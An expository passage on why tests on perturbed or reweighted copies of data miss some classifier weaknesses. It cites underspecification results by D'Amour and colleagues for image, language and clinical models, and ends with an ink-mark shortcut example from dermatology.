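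Tests on perturbed copies also can't detect a change in what the label means if the copies keep the old labels. Suppose doctors revise the criteria for a disease, so that 5% of patients in the test set would now get a different diagnosis. A classifier that scored 90% under the old criteria could score anywhere from 85% to 95% under the new ones. Blurring the images or changing the mix of patients won't show where in that range its score would fall. A tester can relabel the copies, but only after someone has stated the new criteria.

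Differences between classifiers that look equally good are the hardest problem to detect. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of their accuracy. The four corruptions come from ImageNet-C at its highest severity, and ObjectNet contains real photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings.

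| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

On 50,000 images, chance errors alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.2 points at most. The networks therefore differed in how well they classified pixelated images, although the ordinary test couldn't distinguish them. None of the correlations between tests was clearly different from zero, so a developer who picked the best of the 50 networks on pixelated images would have no good reason to expect it to be the best on low-contrast ones.

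Language models showed the same pattern. D'Amour and colleagues produced 100 versions of a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the random seeds. On one standard test, all scored between 83.4% and 84.4%. Their scores on tests with spelling errors, negations or misleading word overlap varied much more. Scores on these special tests were mostly weakly correlated with each other, except for some pairs designed to detect the same weakness.

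Well-chosen perturbations can reveal some of these hidden differences. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. To test whether the networks relied on hospital routine as well as the patient's condition, they shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The networks performed worse, and their performance differed more from one network to another. Two networks that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients or at different times.

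A result on perturbed copies therefore applies only to the trained classifier that was tested, not to the method that produced it. If the developer retrains the classifier, even on the same data, the tester has to repeat the test.

No fixed list of perturbations is sure to reveal every such difference. For a simple kind of neural network, D'Amour and colleagues show that a small shift in the inputs can triple one network's error while hardly affecting another network that has the same error on unshifted inputs. The shift that does this depends on the random numbers used to set up the network. A search tailored to a particular network may find the damaging shift, but a list written in advance will probably miss it.

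Reweighting is more limited, because two classifiers that give the same answer for every case in the test set get the same score on every reweighted copy. Suppose a doctor has drawn an ink mark beside every cancerous mole in a test set and beside none of the harmless ones. A classifier that responds to the ink and one that responds to the mole can both score 100% under any weighting, but only the second will work on unmarked skin. A tester who suspected that the ink mattered could tell them apart by erasing it from the images.
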